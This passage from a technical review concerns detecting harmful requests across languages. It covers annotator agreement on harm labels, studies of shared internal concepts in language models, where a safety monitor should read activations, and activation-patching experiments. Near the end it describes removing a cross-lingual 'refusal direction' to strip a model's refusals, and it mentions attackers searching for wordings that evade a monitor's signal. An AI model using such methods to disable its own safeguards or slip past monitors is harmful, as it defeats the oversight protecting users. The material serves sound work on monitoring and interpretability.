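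These disagreements did little damage to translation. Levin and colleagues combined an English analyser from Pittsburgh with an Italian generator from Trento and tested them on transcripts of speech that the developers had not seen. Judges found 73% of the translations acceptable, compared with 70% for German and 77% for Japanese, where the same site had written both the analyser and the generator. An Italian speaker will probably understand a request for a twin room translated from either label. Such a disagreement matters more for a monitor if the two labels fall on opposite sides of its threshold.

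The format later grew to cover a second project, NESPOLE, whose users asked more varied questions about holidays and later about medical symptoms. Levin, Gates and colleagues (2002), in *Balancing Expressiveness and Simplicity in an Interlingua for Task Based Dialogue*, relabelled the older conversations with the new version, and the share of sentences that no label fitted fell from 7.3% to 2.4%. But with the new version, translation worked noticeably better when the same site had written both the analyser and the generator. The developers suspected that the sites agreed less about the richer labels, though they may also have concentrated on different topics.

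Levin, Langley and colleagues (2003) then measured agreement directly in *Domain Specific Speech Acts for Spoken Language Translation*. By this time their database contained 72 speech acts and 1,168 domain actions.

| Comparison | Speech acts | Domain actions |
|---|---|---|
| C-STAR format, across two sites | 82% | 65% |
| NESPOLE format, within one site | 94% | 88% |
| NESPOLE format, across sites | 89% | 62% |

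The gap between 88% and 62% is the most useful result here for people who label harm. All the coders were experts using the same written rules, but those who worked in the same building agreed far more often. They had presumably developed shared habits that weren't in the rules. A company that measures agreement only within its own labelling team may therefore greatly overestimate the agreement others would reach using its definitions.

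The Interchange Format is only a partial precedent for labelling harmful intent. Travellers had good reason to make their intentions plain because they wanted the agent to understand them, and annotators could label a request for a twin room without working out why the traveller wanted one. A person with harmful intent has a purpose beyond the request and a reason to hide it. These measurements also did not establish that the labels suited every language equally well. In 2002, the developers acknowledged that they had no numerical measure of language independence, and they defended their claim to it by pointing to the kinds of mismatch that their labels avoided.

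### Graphs of whole sentences

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a more recent way to write down the meaning of a whole sentence. It represents "The boy wants to go" as a graph with three nodes, for the wanting, the boy and the going. Three links mark the boy as the one who wants, the going as what he wants, and the boy as the one who goes. Sentences that express the same basic meaning in different grammar should get the same graph. But *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) says that AMR is "heavily biased towards English" and is not an interlingua. Most of its concepts are English words or numbered senses of English verbs.

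Researchers usually compare two AMR graphs with a score called smatch. They break each graph into small statements, pair up the nodes to produce the most matches, and combine the shares of matching statements in the two graphs. The graph above contains six statements, three naming the nodes and three describing the links. If a second annotator leaves out the link that marks the boy as the one who goes, all five statements in the second graph match five of the six in the first, and the smatch score is 0.91.

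Banarescu and colleagues had four experts annotate 100 news sentences and 80 web sentences, then agree on a final graph for each through discussion. The experts' original graphs scored 0.83 against the final ones for news and 0.79 for web text. When newly trained annotators worked in pairs on 382 web sentences, their two graphs for each sentence scored 0.71 against each other on average. Different people often drew somewhat different graphs even for English sentences.

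In *Not an Interlingua, But Close* (2014), Xue, Bojar and colleagues tested whether the graphs carry over to other languages. They translated 100 English sentences from a blog about road building in Virginia into Chinese and Czech, had annotators draw a graph for each translation, and compared these with the English graphs. The Chinese graphs matched the English ones better than the Czech graphs did, even though Czech, unlike Chinese, is related to English.

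Some of the differences came from the annotators' choices. For example, they treated one sentence as two coordinated statements in Chinese but as a main clause with a relative clause in English, and clearer rules could remove that difference. Other differences came from the languages themselves. The English text uses "tells the tale" where the Chinese translation has a single verb, so the English graph has an extra node for the tale.

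Urešová, Hajič and Bojar (2014), in *Comparing Czech and English AMRs*, compared the graphs for 100 Czech-English sentence pairs. Only 29 pairs had graphs with the same structure. Ignoring small local differences, such as one word in place of a phrase, would raise this to 47. Only four pairs were identical when the labels on the links also had to match, and two of those were interjections.

Many of the mismatched labels come from how linguists wrote their dictionaries, not from how the languages work. In "The window broke", the English dictionary numbers the window as the second participant, the place for things acted on, while the Czech one numbers it as the first. A simple conversion table could fix many cases like this. Other differences would be harder to remove. One English sentence says that a man commutes "back and forth", but the natural Czech translation says only that he commutes.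 The English annotator kept "back and forth", so the graphs differ even though the meaning is the same.

The count of 29 includes both differences between languages and ordinary disagreement between annotators. The two can't be separated because nobody had measured how often two Czech annotators would draw the same graph for the same sentence. English annotators scored only about 0.7 to 0.8 against each other or an agreed version, so many pairs of graphs would have differed even if both sentences had been in the same language.

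### A multilingual successor

Researchers adapted AMR to many languages, but the more a language differed from English, the more its version of AMR differed from the original and from the other versions. Bonn, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Broad Infrastructure for Uniform Meaning Representations*, give this as a major reason for creating a successor, Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR). Its first release, in July 2023, had 2,202 sentences in English, Chinese and four indigenous languages of the Americas: Arapaho, Navajo, Kukama and Sanapaná.

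UMR uses both shared and language-specific labels. All languages share the same relations, attributes such as number and person, and abstract concepts. Concrete concepts come from each language's own words. In Arapaho, for instance, a single verb means "tie up horses". Annotators keep the whole verb as a concept and add a separate node for the horses, so that they can link it to other mentions of them. This is close to Hovy and Nirenburg's modest idea of neutrality, since the designers use common labels where they can find them and do not require one vocabulary for everything.

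Annotators have to add more that is not in the text for some languages than for others. Sanapaná storytellers often switch between characters' speech without any word for "said", so the annotators had to insert many speaking events. *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* (Zeman and Gamba, 2026) found that 53% of the nodes in the Sanapaná graphs correspond to no word in the sentence, compared with 20% in English and 10% in Czech. Annotators probably have more room to disagree when they have to supply about half of the nodes.

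By March 2026 a second release covered eight languages, including the newly added Czech and Latin, but about 98% of its nodes were Czech. Zeman and Gamba note that no dataset with two independent annotations of each sentence was publicly available. In *From the Prague Dependency Treebank to the Uniform Meaning Representation*, Lopatková, Hledíková and colleagues compared two annotators on a sample of Czech and traced the sources of their disagreement. In *Comparing Manual and Automatic UMRs for Czech and Latin*, Štěpánek, Zeman and colleagues (2025) identify a likely cause: UMR's rules permit several graphs, with more or less detail, for the same meaning. The designers have made the scheme fit more languages but have not yet shown that annotators in different languages would draw matching graphs.

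The scoring method also affects how much agreement researchers find. Smatch pairs as many nodes as possible, including unrelated ones that happen to share a label. In an example by Zeman and Gamba, two annotators draw graphs for "You are the manager of the business". One includes a node for the person addressed, and the other includes a node for the speaker. Smatch can match these nodes because both are persons. Zeman and Gamba also compared human graphs with automatically produced ones for 209 English sentences. The same graphs scored 32% with smatch, 25% with Zeman and Gamba's own method, which relies on the words each node comes from, and 18% with a third measure. Agreement figures from projects that used different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

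### Agreement on harm

The available agreement figures are not much better when annotators only choose between two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", instead of searching a large ontology or drawing a graph. For *WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024), three people labelled each item in an English test set of prompts and model replies. The paper measures their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful, 0.50 for whether a reply was harmful and 0.72 for whether the model had refused.

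If half of the prompts were harmful, two annotators with a kappa of 0.55 would disagree on between a fifth and a quarter of them. The figure is close to IAMTC's 0.58 for WordNet concepts, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison and the test set includes deliberately disguised prompts. Still, reducing thousands of labels to two has not made the judgement easy. Agreement on refusals may be higher because annotators can usually see in the text whether a model refused, whereas to call a prompt harmful they have to judge what might follow from an answer and how bad it would be.

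Judgements also vary between countries that share a language. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same English posts. All five countries agreed on the label for only 56.2% of the posts, and the two countries that differed most gave different labels to 26%. Agreement was still well above chance, since all five would have agreed on about 6% of the posts if each had labelled half of them as hateful at random. Much of the disagreement came from sarcasm and divisive topics. The language models Lee and colleagues tested best matched the labels from the mostly English-speaking Western countries.

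In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked more than 4,000 people from 21 countries to judge whether sentences were offensive, using about 4,500 sentences in all. The judgments differed substantially between regions, and the differences were related to the annotators' moral values, such as how much weight they gave to authority or purity. More careful instructions would probably not remove such disagreements.

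Hate speech and offensive remarks differ from harmful requests, and people may agree more about bomb-making instructions than about an insult. In *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about a wider range of harms. People in every country considered the worst kinds of content far worse than the rest, but countries differed significantly over which kinds those were. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set one threshold for the whole world, because one threshold makes sense only if people would put the cases in roughly the same order.

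Evidence from several languages is harder to interpret. Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, reported average alphas of 0.15 for English tweets, 0.24 for French and 0.20 for Arabic. Their annotators made several detailed judgements about each tweet, including its target and its type of hostility, which partly explains the low figures. But the tweets were different in each language, so the results do not show whether English, French and Arabic speakers would label the same message in the same way. The studies by Lee and Davani do not show this either, because their participants came from many countries but all read English. IAMTC had also left this question unanswered twenty years earlier.

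How much these disagreements harm a detector depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random mistakes are fairly easy to fix by majority vote. If three annotators each label a prompt correctly 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But if most people in one country consider a post hateful and most people in another do not, hiring more annotators will only confirm the difference. A developer then has to choose whose judgement to follow, or use different thresholds in different places.

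Experience with the Interchange Format suggests that annotators would agree more often on narrow, concrete categories. The label "asks for instructions for making a weapon" depends less on an annotator's values than "harmful" does, although people would still disagree about whether kitchen knives and hunting rifles count as weapons. With separate categories, developers could also report agreement for each one and have more confidence in a monitor's alarms where agreement is high.

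Developers who translate an English test set usually keep the English labels, as Balani and Panda did, which assumes that the correct label does not depend on the language. This is reasonable for a request to build a bomb but doubtful for prompts about religion, sex or politics, even before anyone adapts their details to local culture. Developers could check the assumption by asking speakers of each language to label a sample of the translations without seeing the English labels. They would also need two independent sets of labels within each language to separate differences between languages from ordinary differences of opinion, which nobody could do with the Czech and English graphs.

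## Observations of shared concepts inside language models

Even perfect labels would not help a monitor if the model represented an English request and its Swahili translation in unrelated ways. The simplest way to check is to record the model's activations for texts in several languages and compare them, without changing anything inside the model.

### Reading layers through the vocabulary

A language model normally chooses its next token only after the last layer. For every token *t* in its vocabulary, it stores a list of numbers *u*ₜ that is as long as the list of activations. The token's score is *u*ₜ · *h*, where *h* is the list of final activations, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

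*P*(*t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*) / Σₛ exp(*u*ₛ · *h*)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Since the activations have the same length at every layer, researchers can apply this step to an earlier layer and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. They call this technique the logit lens.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. For example, a prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives the French "fleur" (flower), so the model should supply the Chinese word 花. At each layer, they took the activations of the prompt's last token, applied the model's output step, which normally runs only after the final layer, and recorded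 the probabilities of 花 and of the English "flower". They used only Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly.

The largest model had 80 layers. When it translated from a language other than English into Chinese, the probabilities up to layer 40 were spread almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was the most likely. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

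Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They preferred this explanation to the idea that the model translated the word into English first, because most of what the middle layers contained had little effect on the score of any word.

An invented example shows how this could work, using three numbers that stand for the language, the concept of a flower, and other information about the text. If the stored list is (1, 2, 0) for "flower" and (−1, 1, 0) for 花, activations of (0, 3, 5) give "flower" a score of 6 and 花 a score of 3. If these were the only two words, "flower" would have a probability of 95%, even though the language number is zero, because it is more closely tied to the concept. The 5 has no effect. If the late layers change the activations to (−3, 3,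 0), the scores become 3 and 6, and 花 has the 95% probability instead.

The vocabulary may also partly explain the detour through English. When the task was only to repeat a word, the Chinese word became likely at about the same time as its English equivalent. In German, French and Russian, where many of the test words had no token of their own, the English word became likely first.

Llama 2's English-biased concepts resemble what Sérasset and Boitet called "disambiguated abstract English" in UNL, but Llama 2's bias came from training rather than from a shared working language.

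### The semantic hub

Results from one family of English-dominated models cannot show whether models favour English itself or whichever language dominates their training text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, therefore compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 with Baichuan 2, whose main language is Chinese, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. They hypothesise that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever form the inputs take. They took the name from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses.

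The researchers first ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through the models. At every layer, they measured the similarity between the activations for each sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average similarity between unrelated sentences. Even in BLOOM, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

Results from the logit lens varied more between models. When the Llama models processed Chinese text, English tokens dominated the middle layers. When Baichuan 2 processed English text, Chinese tokens dominated, so the dominant language seems to depend on the training data. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. A model can therefore represent translations similarly even when the logit lens shows no intermediate language.

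Wu and colleagues found similar patterns for arithmetic, computer code, images and sounds. One of their tests came close to comparing activations with the frames of an old interlingua. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formulas that name the seller, the recipient and the thing sold, and gave both to the model as text. Shared words alone could make the activations similar, so they also tested formulas with the two names swapped, which made Evelyn the seller. The activations for the sentence were still closer to those for the correct formula, though in BLOOM this happened little more often than chance.

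This suggests that the activations record who did what to whom, as well as which words occurred. A monitor needs that information to distinguish "my neighbour wants to poison me" from "I want to poison my neighbour".

### English, neutral or separate

By 2025 researchers held three different positions on what the middle layers contain. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued that models make their main word choices in a space centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as articles and prepositions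 seldom did in Llama and Aya.

The count has some weaknesses. A word spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, could be counted as English even though it is equally Dutch. English words under the lens would also be expected if the model represented a neutral concept to which English words are more closely tied, as in the flower example. Schut and colleagues also found that steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations, worked best with directions computed from English.

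*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) supports the neutral position. It reports that English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, while those of BLOOM had a mixture of languages. Within each model, the mixture was similar whatever language the question was in. The paper concludes that multilingual models have a concept space of their own, which need not match any one language. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes the third position, the hypothesis that large models may work in separate subspaces for different languages, which would limit transfer from one language to another.

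Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, showed that the answer depends heavily on the instrument. They applied several methods to the same activations, in experiments with up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The ordinary logit lens put the most weight on English.
- A "tuned" lens, which first learns to convert each layer's activations into the final layer's, favoured the languages of the task.
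- A geometric method, which compares the activations with clusters fitted to texts in each language, also put less weight on English than the ordinary lens did. In some models, however, it often picked a third language that was neither English nor the language of the task.

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it can hide an intermediate English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues did not use it. The geometric method learns its clusters from texts sorted by input language, which makes it sensitive to traces of that language. In the two models whose training Bayazit and colleagues could follow, the lens and the geometric method often disagreed about the dominant language throughout training. We cannot tell which method is right, or whether the question has a single answer, because nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language.

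For monitoring, the dispute matters less than whether requests in different languages end up in the same region. A probe reads activations directly, so it can use the part that doesn't affect the choice of words, which the lens cannot show.

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, looked for a region of shared representations across 31 languages, 13 of them low-resource. They found a shared core in the middle layers, but also fragmented representations outside it. High-resource languages matched each other well, as did languages from the same family or part of the world, but matches involving low-resource languages were weaker. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found a similar mixture in newer models that solve mathematical problems. The correct answer emerged through the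 layers in much the same way in every language, but the activations for high-resource languages were closer to those for English.

Wilie and colleagues measured the overlap by looking at the nearest neighbours of each sentence's activations. *B* is the share of a language's sentences whose neighbours include enough other languages, and *R* is the share of the other languages that appear at least once among the neighbours. The overlap score is 2*BR*/(*B* + *R*), so a language scores well only if both are high. If *B* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.9, for example, the score is 0.72. When they trained a model further on mathematical problems in a single language, the overlap in its early layers broke down, and the model got worse in other languages. Keeping the early layers fixed during training prevented most of this damage. Developers who fine-tune a model in one language should therefore retest its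 monitor in the others.

### Comparing features across languages

Overall similarity does not reveal which concepts two languages share. To find out, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of simpler parts:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text. The list *b* is the same for every text. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations as accurately as it can with only a few features active at once. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 33,000 features, of which roughly 70 are active for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

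They can then list the most important features for a concept in each of two languages, *A* and *B*, and calculate the Jaccard overlap:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

This is the *J* from the measure of agreement between annotators, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, with features in place of labels. Suppose the top five features are 3, 8, 15, 40 and 77 in English and 8, 21, 40, 52 and 90 in Hindi. The lists share two of eight distinct features, so the overlap is 0.25. With lists this short, the overlap is low even when several features match. One shared feature gives 0.11 and three give 0.43.

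Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, compared features for concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For each concept in each language, they trained a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and estimated which 32 features influenced it most. For the same concept, two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, an overlap of 50% of the distinct features in the two sets. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender. The average overlap between different grammatical concepts was about 14%.

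The two models gave similar results, although Llama 3 learned mostly from English text and Aya was built for all 23 languages. A model apparently does not need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that removing the shared features reduced the probes' performance almost to chance, so the probes were not relying mainly on separate features for each language. They suggest that the common language inside these models consists of concepts rather than English words, though they expect the concepts to be biased towards English.

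That is encouraging for monitoring, but grammar is an easy case because nearly every sentence contains examples of number or tense, and linguists had labelled them with one scheme for all the languages. Harmful requests are much rarer in training text, and people agree less about what counts as one.

### Safety features in Llama, Gemma and Qwen

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, August 2026) compared safety features in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. It examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in versions trained to follow instructions.

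Upadhyaya and Sikdar started with 7,745 English questions about potentially harmful uses of technology and machine-translated them into the other seven languages. Each model answered the questions, and three other language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. For every layer and language, the researchers then selected the five features at the end of the prompt that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one, and calculated how much these features overlapped between languages.

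Languages shared few features in the early layers, where no pair had an average overlap above 0.096 in any model. This is less than one feature in five. Sharing rose sharply in the middle layers. In Gemma, the overlap between German and Chinese reached 0.429 for features that predicted harmless answers. The features predicted the verdict best in the late layers, but sharing had fallen again there in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, sharing kept rising, and the overlap between Arabic and Russian reached 0.515 for features that predicted harmful answers.

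| Model | Layers | Best layer for predicting harmful answers, English | Best layers, other languages | Where sharing peaks | Highest overlap of English with another language, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32 | 19 | 26–31 | Middle | 0.033 |
| Qwen | 28 | 21 | 21–26 | Late | 0.125 |
| Gemma | 42 | 40 | 28–39 | Middle | 0.042 |

English shared the fewest late-layer features with other languages in all three models. This is surprising because the logit lens often places English near the centre of a model's concepts. But the lens shows which words are close to the activations, while these features predict how the model will behave. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so models may have learned English-specific ways of deciding whether to refuse. This is a guess that the study did not test.

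An autoencoder can divide one concept among several features that point in nearly the same direction, so two lists can contain related features even when they have none in common. Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore also compared the features' directions. For each feature on one list, they calculated its cosine similarity to the closest feature on the other, then averaged the results. English was isolated by this measure too.

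The paper uses the same method to compare harm features with features that identify the language of the prompt. In the late layers, the similarity averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, where it reached 0.57 for Hindi. In Gemma it was only about 0.08 to 0.13. The directions for harm and for language therefore partly overlap in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, although a monitor needs to tell them apart. The paper contradicts itself on whether features for harmful or harmless answers are more closely tied to language.

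The study's biggest limitation for monitoring is that it chose features by whether the model's answer was harmful, not by whether the request was. A refusal to give bomb-making instructions counts as harmless, so the features partly reflect the decision to refuse. A concept monitor is supposed to recognise the request even when the model is about to comply.

Five features are also a small sample, whereas a probe can draw on all the activations. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen learned mostly from English text, so they may describe Hindi activations less well. Upadhyaya and Sikdar reported the autoencoders' general accuracy only on the training mixture and on English Wikipedia articles. The isolation of English is a good reason to test English-trained probes carefully, but it is not evidence that they fail.

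### Where a monitor should read

These results make the choice of layer important. A late layer may give the clearest signal within each language but use different features for each. Languages share more features in a middle layer, though the signal there may be weaker.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, propose a way to find the layer with the most common ground. They run the same requests through a model in several languages and group the activations in two ways, first by language and then by request. A silhouette score measures how well each grouping fits. For a single point, it is

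*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to other points in its own group and *b* is the average distance to points in the nearest other group. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the score is 0.6. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated groups, and negative scores mean that points tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

In Llama-3.1-8B, grouping by language fitted well in the early and late layers and poorly in between, while grouping by request fitted well only in the middle layers. At the best middle layer, "How can I build a bomb?" formed one cluster in English, Swahili and Bengali, and a question about starting an illegal brothel formed another. Yang and colleagues call the layer where the difference between the scores for the two groupings is greatest the semantic bottleneck. They argue that safety methods based on the last few layers cannot solve the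 problem of low-resource languages, because language dominates there. OMNIGUARD also chooses its layer by comparing translations with unrelated sentences.

Neither method tests whether harmfulness is easy to detect at the chosen layer. A layer could group translations perfectly by topic but put a question about making a poison next to one about treating poisoning. There is separate evidence, though, that the middle layers matter for harm. Aziz and colleagues found that removing a harmfulness direction from the activations reduced refusals most at layer 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma, well before the late peaks in the August study. A plausible explanation is that a model represents the harmfulness of a request first and determines its response later. If so, a monitor for harmful requests should read the earlier layers.

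Balani and Panda chose the layer with the best AUROC on held-out English prompts. That is reasonable if a developer has only English data, but it could select a layer where English is unusually isolated from other languages. It is safer to compare layers on several languages, preferably from different families and with different scripts, and then test the chosen layer on languages not used to choose it. Developers would have to repeat this for every model, since a rule that suits Llama and Gemma could miss the late layers where Qwen's representations of different languages overlap most. They could also combine a middle layer with a late one, because the model computes both anyway.

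### Signals that a model may not use

Similar activations in two languages do not show that the model uses them in the same way. A later layer could respond to a harmfulness signal in English but not in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found something similar, as harmfulness was often still detectable in prompts in low-resource languages that the models answered. A signal found by observation alone could also be a by-product of training with no effect on the output. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes results from the logit lens as "suggestive rather than causal evidence".

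The features of a sparse autoencoder have the same limitation. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found that a few features distinguished closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish very well, yet changing them did not switch the language of the output. The researchers could switch the output to English by changing the activations, but not by changing the features they had identified. The autoencoders also varied in how well they reproduced the activations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored at least 0.90 for a Gemma model, but only 0.45 to 0.73 for a Qwen model and 0.26 to 0.55 for a Llama model. A concept that seems to be missing from the features may be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

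A monitor can still work with a signal that the model doesn't use, but such a signal is less secure because an attacker can look for a wording that removes it and still get the instructions. Hiding information that the model needs to write a useful answer would probably spoil the answer as well.

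## Experiments that change a concept or a language inside a model

To find out whether a model uses a shared representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. If the model uses the same activations for BOOK in every language, replacing the activations for LEMON with them should make it write the word for "book" in whatever language the prompt requires. If those activations are only a by-product of training, the replacement should not affect the output.

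### Copying activations from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this test with a method called activation patching. They run a model on a source prompt and store its activations. They then run the same model on a target prompt, stop at a chosen layer *j*, overwrite the activations of one token with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers finish:

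*h*ⱼ(target) ← *h*ⱼ(source)

Nothing else about the second run changes, so any difference in the output must come from the copied numbers.

Each prompt listed five words with their translations and ended with a word for the model to translate. In one example, the source prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The two prompts shared no concept or language, so the answer showed which prompt had supplied the concept and which had supplied the language.

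The researchers first copied the activations of the last token in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The answer depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 11, the model gave the Chinese word for "lemon", as if nobody had interfered.
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- In later layers, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

Neither prompt asked for "limone". By layer 12, the last token's activations apparently specify that the answer should be in Italian, but don't yet specify the concept. The remaining layers then take the concept from the earlier tokens of the target prompt, which still represent a lemon. Activations copied a few layers later also contain the concept. In this task, the model therefore determines the output language before the concept, but this order is not a general rule, since Dumas and colleagues cite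 work on recalling facts that found the opposite.

In a second experiment, they replaced the activations of the word to be translated, rather than those of the last token, at a chosen layer and all later ones. When the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", combining the concept from one prompt with the output language of the other.

### Averaging a concept over languages

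Two explanations fit these results, and they correspond to the old choice between an interlingua and transfer. The model might represent BOOK independently of any language and then express it in Chinese, which requires one output mechanism per language. Or it might represent a specifically German BOOK and convert it into Chinese, which requires a mechanism for each pair of languages.

To test whether a model represents concept and language separably, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept over five source prompts. The words to translate were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and each prompt asked for a different output language. If the activations are the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging leaves the concept part unchanged and blends the language parts. In an invented example with one number for each part, BOOK is (4, 3), (4, −1)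 and (4, −2) in three languages, and the average is (4, 0). But if concept and language are inseparable, BOOK might be (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4), and the average is (0, 0), which no longer represents a book.

The model translated into Chinese better from activations averaged over prompts with different language pairs than from the activations of a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair did not produce this improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages, not just from reducing noise. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. They found the same pattern in six other models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, including Aya 23.

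The averaged activations also worked for longer answers. When the researchers inserted them into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, the model wrote definitions about as close to the reference definitions as when the prompt contained the word itself, and sometimes closer.

This is strong evidence against the pure form of the second explanation, in which every concept is tied to a language, but it doesn't rule out a mixture. A concept with a large shared part and smaller language-specific shades of meaning would also survive averaging, and Dumas and colleagues say that finer tests are needed to detect such entanglement. They also used very simple concepts, mostly things one can draw, and did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), for which many languages have no equivalent. Harmful requests are more complicated than these simple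 concepts, because the same objects and actions can occur in harmless requests.

### Exchanging the parts of a question about opposites

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on a small computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers split the model's activations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and other features determined the language of the answer.

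The researchers then tested this account by exchanging one part at a time.

| Part exchanged | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Replaced the features for smallness with features for heat | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
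| Language | Replaced the early features that identify the language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The replacement features for synonyms and for heat came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This result is closer to an interlingua frame than the results of the word translation experiments were, because the model combined an operation with the concept it applied to, and the researchers could change either one without affecting the other.

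To exchange the operations, however, the researchers had to set the synonym features to about six times their strength in an ordinary prompt about synonyms. The features they had found were probably only part of what the model uses for the task. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

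The features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, while French and Chinese answers depended more on additional language-specific features. In the dispute over whether models think in English, this fits the compromise view that concepts are shared across languages but lie closest to English words.

Larger models may share more features between languages. The researchers compared paragraphs on many subjects with their French and Chinese translations and counted the features that were active in both versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did, and the difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts. This is encouraging for monitoring today's much larger models, but the researchers tested only two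 models, and they measured overlap in ordinary paragraphs, not in harmful requests.

### A refusal direction that crosses languages

The most direct experiments on safety have changed whether a model refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended work by Arditi and colleagues, who had found a single direction that largely controls refusal in English.

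Wang and colleagues start from the usual difference between average activations, here for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They compute it at many layers and at several tokens, which gives many candidates. They keep the candidate whose removal most reduces the model's tendency to refuse, which they measure from the first token of its reply:

refusal score = log *P*(refusal words) − log *P*(all other words)

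The refusal words are typical openings such as "Sorry", with a separate list for each language. If their total probability is 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and if it is 0.2, the score is about −1.4. The researchers also discard harmful prompts with a negative score before computing the averages, so the direction comes only from prompts the model is inclined to refuse.

The researchers translated the prompts into 13 languages and tested several families of open models. When they removed the English direction from the activations, refusals largely disappeared in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Adding a direction made the models refuse more. With the English direction added, for example, Gemma-2-9B answered none of the harmful requests in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, a West African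 language, where the share it answered fell only from 58% to 28%.

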